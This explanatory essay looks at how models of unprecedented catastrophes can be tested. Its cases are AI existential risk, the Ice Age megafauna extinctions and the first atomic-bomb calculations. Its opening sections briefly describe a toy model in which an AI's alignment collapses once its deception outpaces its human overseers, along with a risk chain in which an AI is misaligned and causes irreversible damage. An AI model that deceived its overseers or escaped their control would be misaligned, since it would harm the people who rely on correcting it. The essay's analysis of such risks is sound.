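# Testing mathematical models of unprecedented catastrophes

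## The demand for a model, and what would count as a model and a test

A mathematical model of a catastrophe is a calculation of how likely the catastrophe is, how it would unfold or how much damage it would do. Insurers and health agencies routinely use such models for floods and epidemics, and can judge their accuracy against a long record of earlier events. No such record exists for a nuclear winter, a worldwide collapse of industry, or an artificial intelligence taking power from the people who built it. Each would be a one-time transition, a change that happens at most once in the system under study, so nobody can measure its frequency beforehand. People have still built models of these events, and have argued for decades over what the results are worth.

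### Cowen's challenge

The argument intensified over AI in the spring of 2023. In May, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen appeared on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the episode description in Cowen's post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain.

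The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces a passage in which Cowen told Roberts that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". (X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss.) After some twenty years of serious discussion, he could not find one for AI. He said there were plenty for COVID and climate change. You might dislike those models, but you could look at them and make up your mind, and then people tested them against data. Cowen had made a similar demand in April. According to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), he responded to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans with a blog post whose title ended "Model this!"

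Joe Brenton then opened a question on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions, asking whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of AI existential risk. Because the outcome depended on Cowen's acknowledgement, traders were betting on what he would accept as a model as much as on anyone's mathematics. In an exchange recorded in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Brenton suggested that a project called MTAIR, which lays out the argument for AI catastrophe as a series of conditional steps, might resolve the question as yes. Samuel Dylan Martin agreed that it was plausibly a model of how the world is supposed to end.

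Another commenter built a small simulation in which an AI's alignment, the fit between its aims and people's, rises at first and then drops fast once its skill at deception exceeds the capacity of its human overseers. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who by this account found it cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, since equations are easy to write and Cowen's harder demand was for the data.

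Cowen's doubts about extinction seem to have lasted. In an interview with *The Point*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world. But he does expect the technology to matter a great deal. Ryan Bourne, introducing a Cato Institute podcast, counted him among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both vast riches and large-scale job losses. So Cowen can accept that AI may become far more capable and still doubt that this would lead to catastrophe. This is why some of the models people offered him did not address his doubts. Several models of AI-driven economic growth existed by 2023, but they end with machines automating the economy and no human deaths.

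### Sloths, and the pretence of knowledge

One reply on the forum LessWrong, whose community Cowen had challenged by name, imagined someone ten million years ago claiming that the descendants of certain African apes might one day threaten the descendants of the ground sloths, big plant-eaters of the Americas. This person would have struggled to find a model to test against data. The apes lived on another continent, a sloth could have crushed an ape in a fight, and there was no trend of apes killing more sloths each millennium to extrapolate. The forecaster would have had to tell a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invent weapons, and Cowen would hardly have accepted that as a mathematical model. Even much later, population numbers gave little sign of the threat. DeLong, in *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, gives estimates of the human population 75,000 years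 ago that range from 10,000 to 400,000. The sloths are now extinct, and in simulations of their extinction human hunters play a large part.

The example shows that a danger can be real when no model of it is available, but it gives much less support to any particular story about the future. Ten million years ago, someone could have told an equally speculative story about the descendants of otters or parrots, and it would have been false. We know with hindsight which lineage did it, but a forecaster needs a reason to choose apes over otters in advance. Cowen can fairly ask what that reason is and how anyone would check it.

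Other people thought the worriers should refuse the challenge. A commenter on the forum post about it, who already had a low opinion of AI risk research, argued that nobody knows which technological paths AI will open, whether they lead to human-level systems, or what preferences such systems would start with and how those would change. The commenter called putting equations on this "pretense of knowledge", the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase, and thought it even less productive than arguing over whether the chance of doom is 1%, 10% or 99%. It would be better, in the commenter's view, to explore the technology and make researchers sensitive to its risks. The economist John Cochrane is similarly skeptical of his own profession's forecasts. On the Cato Institute podcast, he says that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and that their estimates of what climate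 change will do to the economy a century from now were of extraordinarily low quality. He is criticizing the economics of damage and not the physics of warming, but his criticism is a useful caution about the field that Cowen held up as an example.

If we really are that ignorant, our ignorance doesn't favour the optimists. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an earlier piece on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, names the mistake of inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Total uncertainty doesn't justify a probability near zero, or one of 90%. A 2023 column on the AI debate in Advisor Perspectives tried to avoid the problem by accepting that AI development will continue and asking what would make it safer at the margin, rather than asking for a probability of doom in the abstract. That is sensible, but anyone deciding how much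 more to spend on safety still needs some idea of how big the risk is.

### Three calculations that go by the name of model

People in this dispute often talk past each other because they use "model" for quite different calculations.

Cowen's COVID example points to a mechanism model, which is a set of equations for how quantities change and affect each other over time. The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. Each day k × S × I / N people catch it and r × I people recover. The numbers k and r are parameters, which the modeller has to supply. The number of infectious people grows while k × S / N is larger than r, and shrinks once it is smaller. A modeller can estimate k and r from the first few weeks of case counts, then use the next few weeks of counts to see how wrong the estimates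 were. This test can be repeated as new counts arrive, long before the epidemic is over.

A mechanism model of runaway AI would need parameters of its own. One participant in the LessWrong discussion offered $300 for an explicit treatment of the parameter that seemed most important, the return on each round of self-improvement, and compared two loops. In the video game Factorio, mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can also compile an improved version of itself, which then compiles the next version a little better, but nobody expects this process to explode. Both loops are self-improving in the technical sense, but they differ in how the return changes from one round to the next, which somebody would have to measure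 for AI.

A probability chain has no quantities changing over time. Its maker cuts a scenario into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

In the chain Martin had in mind, someone develops an AI system that can plan and act strategically, the system is misaligned, the misalignment does damage once the system is in use, and nobody can undo the damage. Rohit Krishnan had already made a similar list, which New Savanna compares to the Drake equation, the formula astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy we might detect by multiplying a series of factors. Joe Carlsmith's six-step chain has become the standard version for AI. The probabilities mostly come from judgement, and collecting them from specialists by a structured procedure is called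 expert elicitation. The total is sensitive to these estimates, since four steps at 50% each give about 6% and four at 80% give 41%. Martin pointed out that a chain can contain other models, since a mechanism model could supply the probability of a single step.

An economist can leave out the mechanism and the steps together. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, a preliminary paper from Stanford, takes the probability of catastrophe as given and works out what it would be worth paying to lower it. A representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years there is a single draw, in which humanity dies out with probability δ(x), and more spending makes δ smaller. The person picks x to maximise

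u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of life after the draw, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best choice of x, a dollar more for safety adds exactly as much, through the better chance of surviving, as it takes away in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and the best share of income is close to that.

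In the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is δ₀ when nobody spends anything. Spending can remove only part of it, half in his baseline, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With δ₀ at 1%, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade, even when future generations are given no weight. With δ₀ at 0.5%, it is 8.3%. If δ₀ is below roughly 0.24% and the other baseline values are unchanged, optimal spending is zero.

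Changing inputs like this to see how far the result moves is called sensitivity analysis, and here it shows that the disagreement is about the assumed risk. Raising that risk from a quarter of a percent to one percent raises the recommended spending from zero to nearly a sixth of the economy. Jones has no mechanism that yields δ₀. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but uses a much more cautious range of 0% to 2%. Cowen could accept every equation in the paper and still decline to spend anything. But the model is useful to someone who already has an estimate of the risk, because it turns that estimate into a budget and shows that even someone who doesn't care about the far future could want a large one.

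### What agreement with data can establish

If somebody had given Cowen a proper mechanism model, what test would it have had to pass? Geologists argued over this question thirty years earlier, when the US government was planning to bury high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government had to use groundwater models to argue that the site would stay safe for far longer than anyone could wait to see. Agencies and contractors said they had "verified" or "validated" their models. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, replied that no one can do either in the sense intended.

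To verify a model is to establish that it is true, which they argued is possible only in a closed system, where every component has been independently shown to be correct. A proof in logic meets this condition, but a model of water moving through rock does not, because nobody has measured the porosity of all the rock and even the measurements rest on assumptions. They illustrated the problem with a promise: if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper. If it rains and you find me out, you conclude that I said something false, until you learn that my mother has died. The statement was incomplete because it didn't account for events outside the system. If you instead find me at home revising the paper, you may conclude that it is raining, but I could be doing the same in fine weather. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is the same mistake, which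 logicians call affirming the consequent.

When a model doesn't match the data, something is wrong, but it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the main idea or in one of the side assumptions (Oreskes and colleagues call these auxiliary hypotheses) that the modeller needed to get a result. A good match doesn't prove the model right, because quite different models can give the same output, and two errors can cancel each other, often undetectably.

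Validation is a weaker word. Oreskes and colleagues allow it for a model that is internally consistent and has no known or detectable flaws, a usage that describes how well the model is built. They object to the US Department of Energy's usage, in which a validated model reflects how the real world behaves. The terminology remains unsettled. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some held that a model can only be shown to be invalid. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, hold that verification is possible with a high degree of confidence, but by verification they mean checking that the code and the numerical solution are right. They consider it harder to validate the mathematical model itself, so in substance they are closer to Oreskes and colleagues than their wording suggests.

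That leaves confirmation, which comes in degrees. Each observation that agrees with a model gives it some support, and many observations of different kinds give it more. They can come from laboratory experiments, on-site tests or natural analogues. Oreskes and colleagues are more critical of calibration, the adjusting of parameters until the output fits known data. Some hydrologists would calibrate a model on one half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The second comparison typically went badly, so they adjusted the parameters again, and the supposed test became more calibration. Even a model that fits past data may predict poorly. In a footnote, Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which researchers checked the predictions of calibrated groundwater models years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers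 had the system wrong or because it had changed in a way they did not anticipate, as happens by definition in a one-time transition.

Builders of AI models still have to justify them, since Oreskes and colleagues put the burden on the modeller, where public safety is at stake, to show how far a model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence stops. But the same reasoning applies to COVID and climate models, so "tested against data" cannot have meant proof there either. Epidemiologists had a steady supply of observations that could raise or lower confidence in a model. The reasonable form of Cowen's demand is to ask which observations, if any, would do the same for a model of AI catastrophe.

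### What one outcome and thirty quiet years are worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one model over another. It is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the data favor neither model. If the ratio is 20, someone who thought the two models equally likely should now hold odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first.

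A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1, and hardly anyone makes such forecasts. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 5% and another puts it at 50%, a safe century favours the first by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and a catastrophe favours the second by a ratio of 10. Neither result refutes either forecaster, because both results were possible under both forecasts. Testing someone's 5% forecasts requires collecting many of them and checking whether the predicted event happens about one time in twenty, but a one-time transition supplies at most one such forecast to check.

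Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence for choosing between models that predict low annual risks. Suppose one model puts the risk at a constant 0.1% a year and another at a constant 1%. Over a century, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10% under the first and 63% under the second. The probability of thirty quiet years is 0.999³⁰, or 0.970, under the first model and 0.99³⁰, or 0.740, under the second, a ratio of about 1.3. Someone who began at even odds should therefore move only to 57% for the lower-risk model. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes roughly 330 years. One catastrophe would favor the higher-risk model by 10 to 1, enough to offset about 250 quiet years.

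Higher rates are easier to tell apart. Thirty-two quiet years favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 10% by more than 20 to 1, but it takes more than three thousand quiet years to favour 0.01% over 0.1% as strongly. So a few quiet decades are decent evidence against expecting disaster any day now, but almost no evidence against a yearly risk of one in a hundred.

The record is even less useful for testing models of human extinction, because anyone who consults it is alive and will find no extinction in it, whatever the true rate has been. Statisticians call this observation selection bias. On a strict reading, it reduces the likelihood ratio to exactly 1, because survivors were certain to find no extinction under either model. Philosophers dispute whether the strict reading is right.

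Many forecasts of AI catastrophe don't assume a constant yearly rate. They put all the risk after a future transition, such as the arrival of systems that outperform people at nearly everything. One such model might have no risk before the transition and a 20% risk after it, while on a rival model AI is never dangerous. Both give a probability of 1 to there being no catastrophe before the transition, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however long the transition takes to arrive. Critics who point out that people have worried for decades and nothing has happened are therefore citing a fact that doesn't favour either model. (The same fact would slightly favour the transition model over one with a constant risk of 1% a year.) This should be little comfort to the forecasters, because anyone can protect a theory from an uneventful record by moving the danger into the future. A modeller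 who does so should name some other observation on which the theory and its rival disagree.

### Where other evidence might come from

Such an observation can come from retrodiction, a link test or an event count. For a past event, researchers can try retrodiction, which means deriving from the model details that nobody used to build it, such as which species died out and which survived. For a future event, they can often measure a single step of the causal chain without the whole chain occurring. This is a link test. Physicists did one when they counted the neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, years before there was a bomb. An event count compares a predicted frequency with a long record, so it suits accidents that can recur, such as reactor meltdowns, better than one-time transitions.

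An analogue is a different or smaller event that shares part of the catastrophe's mechanism, such as a huge wildfire, whose smoke behaves in some ways like smoke from burning cities. A precursor is a real incident that completes some of the steps leading to the catastrophe and then stops. It is difficult to tell whether a precursor stopped by luck or because the next step is much harder.

Intermediate predictions concern what should happen on the way to the transition, such as how capable AI systems will be by a given year. They look like the best answer to Cowen because they can be checked early and often. But they can distinguish two models only where the models' predictions differ, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a case in which the predictions mostly agreed. Specialists discussed the danger from AI with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record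 of prediction. The two groups agreed on many quantitative forecasts about the future of AI but still disagreed about the risk, so the results of those shared forecasts will not favour either side.

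## Ice Age extinctions: simulating hunters and ground sloths

The ground sloths of the thought experiment died out around the end of the last Ice Age, and scientists have since modeled their extinction mathematically. Most of the other large animals of the Americas died out too. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) puts North America's losses at 37 or more genera (groups of related species), about 80% of the continent's megafauna (animals with an average adult weight of at least 44 kg).

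People have argued about the cause of the extinctions for two centuries. In the 1960s Paul Martin proposed that newly arrived hunters had killed the animals off, an idea that became known as the overkill hypothesis. In its fastest version, called "blitzkrieg", the killing took centuries or less. Other researchers blame the climate, which changed abruptly as the ice sheets melted. In North America people arrived at about the same time as the climate changed, so extinction alone fits both explanations, and testing them requires retrodicting the details.

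### Forty-one species and a hundred hunters

The best-known attempt is John Alroy's *A multispecies overkill simulation of the end-Pleistocene megafaunal mass extinction*, published in *Science* in 2001. The Pleistocene epoch ended about 11,700 years ago. Some earlier simulations had treated all prey as one stock of meat or let the human population grow at a constant rate. Alroy dropped both simplifications, as Bulte, Horan and Shogren point out in *Megafauna extinction* (2006).

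Alroy's simulation starts with roughly a hundred people, who multiply slowly. They hunt at random, killing whatever large plant-eaters they come across instead of seeking out mammoths, and Alroy capped their hunting effort at a low level. Births replace some of the animals killed in each of the 41 prey species, which takes longest for the slow breeders. The calculation then repeats with the new numbers of people and animals. The slow population growth, random hunting and low hunting effort were Alroy's own assumptions. He took the other parameters from published values, and reported that the results held up when he varied the ones that no evidence constrained.

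Slow growth and low effort both make extinction less likely, so these assumptions worked against his conclusion. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, even light hunting was enough to wipe out the animals in the simulation. UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the paper lists three types of ground sloth among the extinct animals. It also quotes Alroy's view that the extinctions happened over about 1,000 years, so slowly that the hunters didn't realise what they were doing until it was too late.

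The simulation correctly predicted the fate of 32 of the 41 species. Tossing a coin for each species would do as well only about once in 4,600 attempts, so the result is clearly not luck. A harder test is to compare it with the prediction that every species died out, which requires no knowledge of hunting. The university's announcement mentions more than 30 mammals hunted to extinction. If about 30 of the 41 species in the simulation died out, that prediction would have been right for about 30 of them. Nearly all of the interesting evidence is therefore in whether the simulation picked the right survivors.

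A rule based on body size would be a tougher benchmark, since big animals breed slowly and any model of hunting will tend to kill slow breeders first. Johnson (2002) compared extinct and surviving mammals and found that extinction went with slow reproduction, not with size itself. The slow breeders that survived mostly lived in closed habitats such as forest, and many were nocturnal or lived in trees, where hunters would seldom have met them. These findings fit Alroy's random hunters rather well but fit badly with blitzkrieg, in which people specialise in the biggest game, and Johnson rejected blitzkrieg as a general account. They also mean that much of Alroy's score could come from a single input, the breeding rate, which a one-line rule could use just as well.

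Alroy said that moose, elk and bison survived because they had a broader distribution and could move into what is now Canada as the glaciers melted. He added that they may also have learned to avoid people, having lived alongside them for longer, a suggestion that proved contentious.

### Prey that never learn

Brook and Bowman's 2002 paper *Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions* showed that the results of such simulations are highly sensitive to how naive the prey are about human hunters. The modellers had made an assumption about naivety implicitly. None of the parameters usually listed is labelled "naivety", so it is easy to miss where the assumption enters the model.

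A set of equations for the giant ground sloth *Megatherium* makes it visible. They come from Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho, in *Climate change, human overkill, and the extinction of megafauna* (2017). *Megatherium* weighed nearly four tonnes and lived in the drier and cooler parts of South America. If N is the number of sloths this year, then

N next year = N + r × N × (1 − N / K) − D × N / K

K is the number of sloths the land can feed, and r is their growth rate when they are few. D is the number of sloths that the hunters would like to kill in a year:

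D = (people × meat per person per day × 365) / (weight of a sloth × share of it eaten)

The human population follows a growth equation of the same form, with extra deaths when the hunters bring home less meat than they need. The fraction N / K in the last term of the first equation lowers the number of kills as sloths become scarce. When the sloths have fallen to half their original number, hunters find half as many sloths and kill half as many as they want.

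This example uses round values from within the paper's ranges: 700,000 sloths at the start (K), a sloth growth rate of 0.5% a year (r), 65% of each carcass eaten, and 70 grams of sloth per person per day. If D is larger than r × K, which here is 3,500 sloths a year, kills exceed births at every population size and the sloths die out. About 330,000 people would eat that many. A founding group of 100 people, growing by 0.5% a year towards a ceiling of two million, would reach 330,000 in about 1,650 years. At 1.7% a year, it would take under 500 years.

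Now suppose that the sloths become warier as the hunting goes on, so that the catch falls with the square of N / K. When half the sloths remain, hunters get a quarter of what they want instead of half. If the human population reaches two million and wants some 21,000 sloths a year, the sloths disappear under the original equation. Under the altered one, they decline to about 100,000 and stay there, and no level of demand can eliminate them completely. This is a toy calculation, but it shows that an exponent nobody thought to discuss can determine whether the model predicts extinction or survival.

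Better fossils won't easily settle whether the animals were naive, because a skeleton doesn't show how an animal reacted to human hunters. The standard argument for naivety is that African animals evolved alongside humans and mostly survived, while American and Australian animals met skilled hunters for the first time. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the field, accepts a clear link between people and the extinctions but says it is unclear how animals would have adapted to hunters. Animals under heavy human hunting today tend to become smaller and reproduce faster, which is different from becoming wary of people.

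Brook and Bowman also questioned the dates. In Australia and New Guinea the extinctions came well before the end of the Ice Age, so they did not coincide with the melting of the ice. But estimates of how long people and the animals had lived side by side there were still too imprecise to establish that the extinctions were fast.

### Discarding the runs that miss the date

Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho gave each parameter a range and drew values from it at random. Human population growth ranged from 0.2% to 2% a year, consumption of *Megatherium* from 5 to 250 grams per person per day, and the number of people the continent could feed from one to four million. Most ranges came from studies of living hunter-gatherers or from formulas that relate an animal's weight to its density and breeding rate. The ranges for the share of a carcass that people ate and the death rate among hunters when prey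 ran short came from no published source.

The model represented climate through its effect on K. The researchers used 34 fossils from the glacial period to work out which climates *Megatherium* could live in, then mapped where such climates existed after the ice retreated. Combining six statistical methods with five climate simulations gave 30 maps, which on average showed the suitable area shrinking by about 30%. As a check, the researchers held back ten fossils from around 11,000 years ago. The maps placed at least half of these inside the predicted range, which is an acceptable but unimpressive result. The researchers then made 4,000 random blends of the maps and ran each with 100 random draws of the other parameters, for a total of 400,000 simulations.

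Ecologists call the next step pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller compares every run with a pattern in the real record, discards the runs that don't match it, and looks at what the remaining ones have in common. Here the pattern was the date of extinction. The youngest *Megatherium* remains with a reliable radiocarbon date are between 9,250 and 8,040 years old. The simulation had hunters arriving 11,000 years ago, so a run passed if the sloths survived for another 1,750 to 2,960 years. In total, 16% of runs passed. The sloths died out too early in 51%, too late in 8%, and never in about a quarter.

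The 16% depends on the ranges from which the runs were drawn, which were wide, so it is not the probability that hunters caused the extinction. Archaeologists put human population growth in this period at about 0.1% to 0.4% a year. The simulation drew growth rates evenly from between 0.2% and 2%, so only about one run in nine had a rate of 0.4% or less. A narrower range would have given quite different percentages, even with the same model of the sloths.

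The passing runs all combine human population growth below 0.7% a year with at least 70 grams of meat per day and a low death rate when prey is scarce. To produce a blitzkrieg, with the sloths gone within 1,000 years, the simulation needed growth of about 1.7% a year and 175 grams of meat per day. Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho note that the human population only reached such growth rates in the middle of the twentieth century, so a blitzkrieg in the model requires hunter-gatherers to multiply at a modern rate.

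Choosing parameters so that the output matches a date is calibration, in the sense that Oreskes and colleagues criticised. Comparing the chosen growth rate with independent archaeological evidence then tests the model. The passing runs agree reasonably well with that evidence. But the test is weak, because a growth rate of 0.6% would also have passed, and that is 50% above the highest archaeological estimate.

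The date is also a poor filter for the climate half of the model. All 4,000 blends of maps produced some runs with the right date, so the date can't help choose between reconstructions. Patterns that hunting and climate affect differently would help more. Fossils also show where the last animals lived, and ancient DNA holds some evidence of how large a population once was. If a second pattern were independent of the first and ruled out the same share of runs, about 10,000 of the 400,000 runs would match both.

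The starting date may also be wrong. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* (2021) puts the arrival of people at about 15,500 years ago, but finds that the large animals began to decline only about 12,900 years ago, when hunters with a new kind of stone point, the Fishtail, appeared. If serious hunting began then, *Megatherium* survived it for at least 3,650 years, and every run that Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho counted as correct killed it off too soon. Longer survival probably requires even slower human population growth, so correcting the date would strengthen their case against blitzkrieg but invalidate the 16% figure.

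### Several killers, one body

Bulte and colleagues, who are economists, asked why people who lived by hunting mammoths didn't starve before they had killed the last one, a question the ecologists had mostly overlooked. In their model, a human population grows at the rate r × (1 − S / F), where F is the food each household gets and S is what it needs to survive. When F drops below S, the population shrinks and hunts fewer animals, so overkill is possible only if people have something else to eat.

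An economist suggested in 1975 that early farming supplied the food that sustained hunters as mammoths became rare. Bulte and colleagues found that this explanation doesn't work well. A family that can live on plants has less reason to track scarce animals, so farming tends to save the last mammoths. Small game has the opposite effect. Deer breed fast and can feed a growing population after mammoths have become rare, and people hunting deer will sometimes come across a mammoth and kill it. With small game in the model, extinction was a robust outcome.

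This gives the same result as Alroy's simulation, in which big animals die out and many smaller ones survive, but the hunters behave differently. Martin's hunters went after big game, Alroy's took whatever they met, and in the economists' version the mammoths' extinction was close to an accident. In the "sitzkrieg" version of overkill, fire, broken-up habitat and disease did much of the damage alongside hunting. We can't tell which version is right by checking them against a list of extinct and surviving species, because the people who built them already had that list.

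Population histories make the rival explanations easier to tell apart. If hunting was responsible, the number of people should have been rising as the number of animals fell, whereas a climate explanation implies no such relation. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, tested this by using the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a stand-in for population size. The results differed by animal and region, and three cases looked like hunting and five like climate. The 2021 study of North American declines found a correlation with climate and none with human population growth. The Fishtail study of the same year supports hunting as the cause in South America, but it leaves open why the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, survived when hunters probably killed more guanacos than any other animal.

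So the cause may well have varied from place to place. A model that explains the whole extinction with one mechanism could do well at predicting which species died out and still be wrong about why half of them did.

### Was overkill ever at risk of being wrong?

Some archaeologists think that overkill stopped being science long ago. In *A requiem for North American overkill*, Grayson and Meltzer (2003) looked for direct evidence that the Clovis people, the early North American hunters whom Martin blamed, had killed the animals. They found 14 secure sites, 12 with mammoths and two with mastodons, but none for the other 26 genera of extinct plant-eaters. Horse fossils from the period are more common than mammoth fossils, so bad luck in digging is not a good explanation for the missing sites.

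Martin replied that the killing was over so quickly that little trace of it should remain. Grayson and Meltzer found this outrageous. "It is a rare hypothesis that predicts a lack of supporting evidence", they wrote, and they concluded that overkill had become a matter of faith. They also caught Martin arguing the other way about New Zealand, where he cited the many archaeological sites with bones of the moa, a giant flightless bird, as evidence that people had hunted it to extinction. The moa vanished within a few hundred years, so a quick extinction can evidently leave plenty of bones. (Those bones have had 900 years to decay and not 13,000, which is some defence for Martin.)

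Martin claimed more from the rarity of kill sites than likelihood ratios justify. If fast overkill and climatic extinction would both leave few kill sites, their rarity gives a ratio near 1 and favours neither explanation. If overkill should have left more sites than we find, their rarity is evidence against it.

Grayson and Meltzer are also inconsistent when they treat overkill as both untestable and false. Much of their paper consists of evidence against it, which they could not have collected if nothing could count against it. They note that only 15 of the 35 extinct genera (by their count) can be shown to have survived past 12,000 radiocarbon years ago, so many of the others may have died out before Clovis hunters appeared. One of Martin's proposed victims was a rabbit with no evidence of surviving past the coldest part of the Ice Age, at least 7,000 years too early for overkill to explain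 its extinction. The giant deer died out in Ireland when no people lived there. These are reasonable tests, and overkill does poorly on several of them.

An earlier test concerned blitzkrieg. In *On discerning the cause of late Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions* (1996), Beck singled it out as the only explanation of the extinctions with strong predictions made in advance. In the early simulations, hunters advanced south through the continent as a front, killing off the large animals in each region before moving to the next. Bulte and colleagues, citing Beck, report that the fossils do not support an advancing front. Alroy's simulation did not depend on one, and he argued that geographical spread was not a key factor.

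Overkill arguably survived by giving up the prediction that had failed, though Alroy replaced it with others, including the fate of each species and how long people and animals overlapped. His explanation for the missing kill sites, that small bones are fragile, was less convincing. Grayson and Meltzer asked readers to judge whether camels and giant ground sloths had small, fragile bones. European sites from the same epoch are full of horse, bison and reindeer bones.

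### The second colonisation

Everyone accepts the general cause of the moa extinctions in New Zealand, which isn't true of the extinctions in the Americas. People settled New Zealand some 900 years ago and found about 11 species of moa, which weighed from 20 to over 200 kg. All of them were extinct within a few centuries. Alroy's work built on an earlier model of the New Zealand extinctions. The case suggests that a small founding population with simple weapons can quickly drive large animals extinct.

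The moa's extinction doesn't test the effect of hunting on its own. The settlers also burned huge areas of forest and brought rats and dogs, and Grayson and Meltzer say that nobody can tell how much each contributed. They also argue that islands are a poor analogue for a continent, because island populations are small, have nowhere to retreat to, and have no neighbouring populations to replace their losses. If a modeller fitted a hunting rate to the moa's decline and applied it to the mammoth, that rate would include the effects of fire, rats and dogs.

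Still, there are many islands, so one can count how often human arrival led to extinctions. On Mangaia in the Cook Islands, 13 of the 17 land bird species in the archaeological record disappeared before anyone described them in writing. In the West Indies, several species of large rodent disappeared after people came. Grayson and Meltzer, who reject the overkill hypothesis for North America, find that extinctions followed human arrival on nearly every island with a well-studied past.

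In the *Megatherium* simulations, the time to extinction depended mainly on how fast people multiplied, how much meat they ate and how many of them the land could feed. The sloths' own breeding rate and numbers mattered less. Even perfect knowledge of sloth biology would therefore have been little help to the forecaster ten million years ago, who had no hunters to measure and no earlier islands to count. By the time canoes set out for New Zealand, an observer who had seen what happened on the earlier islands would have had good reason to fear for the moa, but could not have said whether hunting, fire or rats would wipe them out.

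## The atomic bomb: calculating a weapon before it existed

When physicists first did calculations for an atomic bomb, nobody had exploded one, and no smaller explosion drew on the same source of energy. But they had a model of the mechanism, and its parameters could be measured in a laboratory. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls used it to calculate that 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough for a chain reaction. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms. Other physicists noticed the error and had corrected most of it by 1942, three years before the first bomb was built.

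### Six hundred grams

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, which physicists call fission. The split releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. A block of ordinary uranium won't do this, because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which slows the neutrons and then absorbs too many of them. The other 0.7%, uranium-235, splits much more readily.

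Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees at the University of Birmingham. The British classed them as enemy aliens but let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Peierls had published a formula for the critical size of a lump of fissile material in 1939. Reed (2025) writes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Peierls put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Early in 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235, though nobody had yet isolated even a gram of it.

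The calculation in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) required two numbers from nuclear physics. One was the number of neutrons per fission, which two independent determinations had put at about 2.3. The other was the fission cross-section σ, the target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement of it for uranium-235 and fast neutrons. They argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission, and assumed a value of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns).

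With n nuclei in each cubic centimetre, a neutron travels an average distance of

λ = 1 / (n × σ)

before it hits one. Frisch and Peierls took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes n about 3.8 × 10²² and λ about 2.6 cm. A small lump loses most of its neutrons through the surface. As it gets bigger, the volume in which neutrons are born grows faster than the surface through which they escape, and at the critical radius the births and losses balance. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, Peierls's formula puts this radius at 0.8 × λ, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

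They also worked out how fast the reaction would go. Fast neutrons travel about 10⁹ centimetres a second, so each one causes a fission after 2.6 billionths of a second, and the number of neutrons multiplies by e (about 2.7) every 4 billionths of a second. At that rate, a single neutron multiplies into enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of the metal in under a quarter of a millionth of a second. The speed matters because the metal is blowing apart in the meantime. With slow neutrons, multiplying by e would take at least 10⁻⁴ seconds, and the bomb would burst with little more force than an ordinary explosive.

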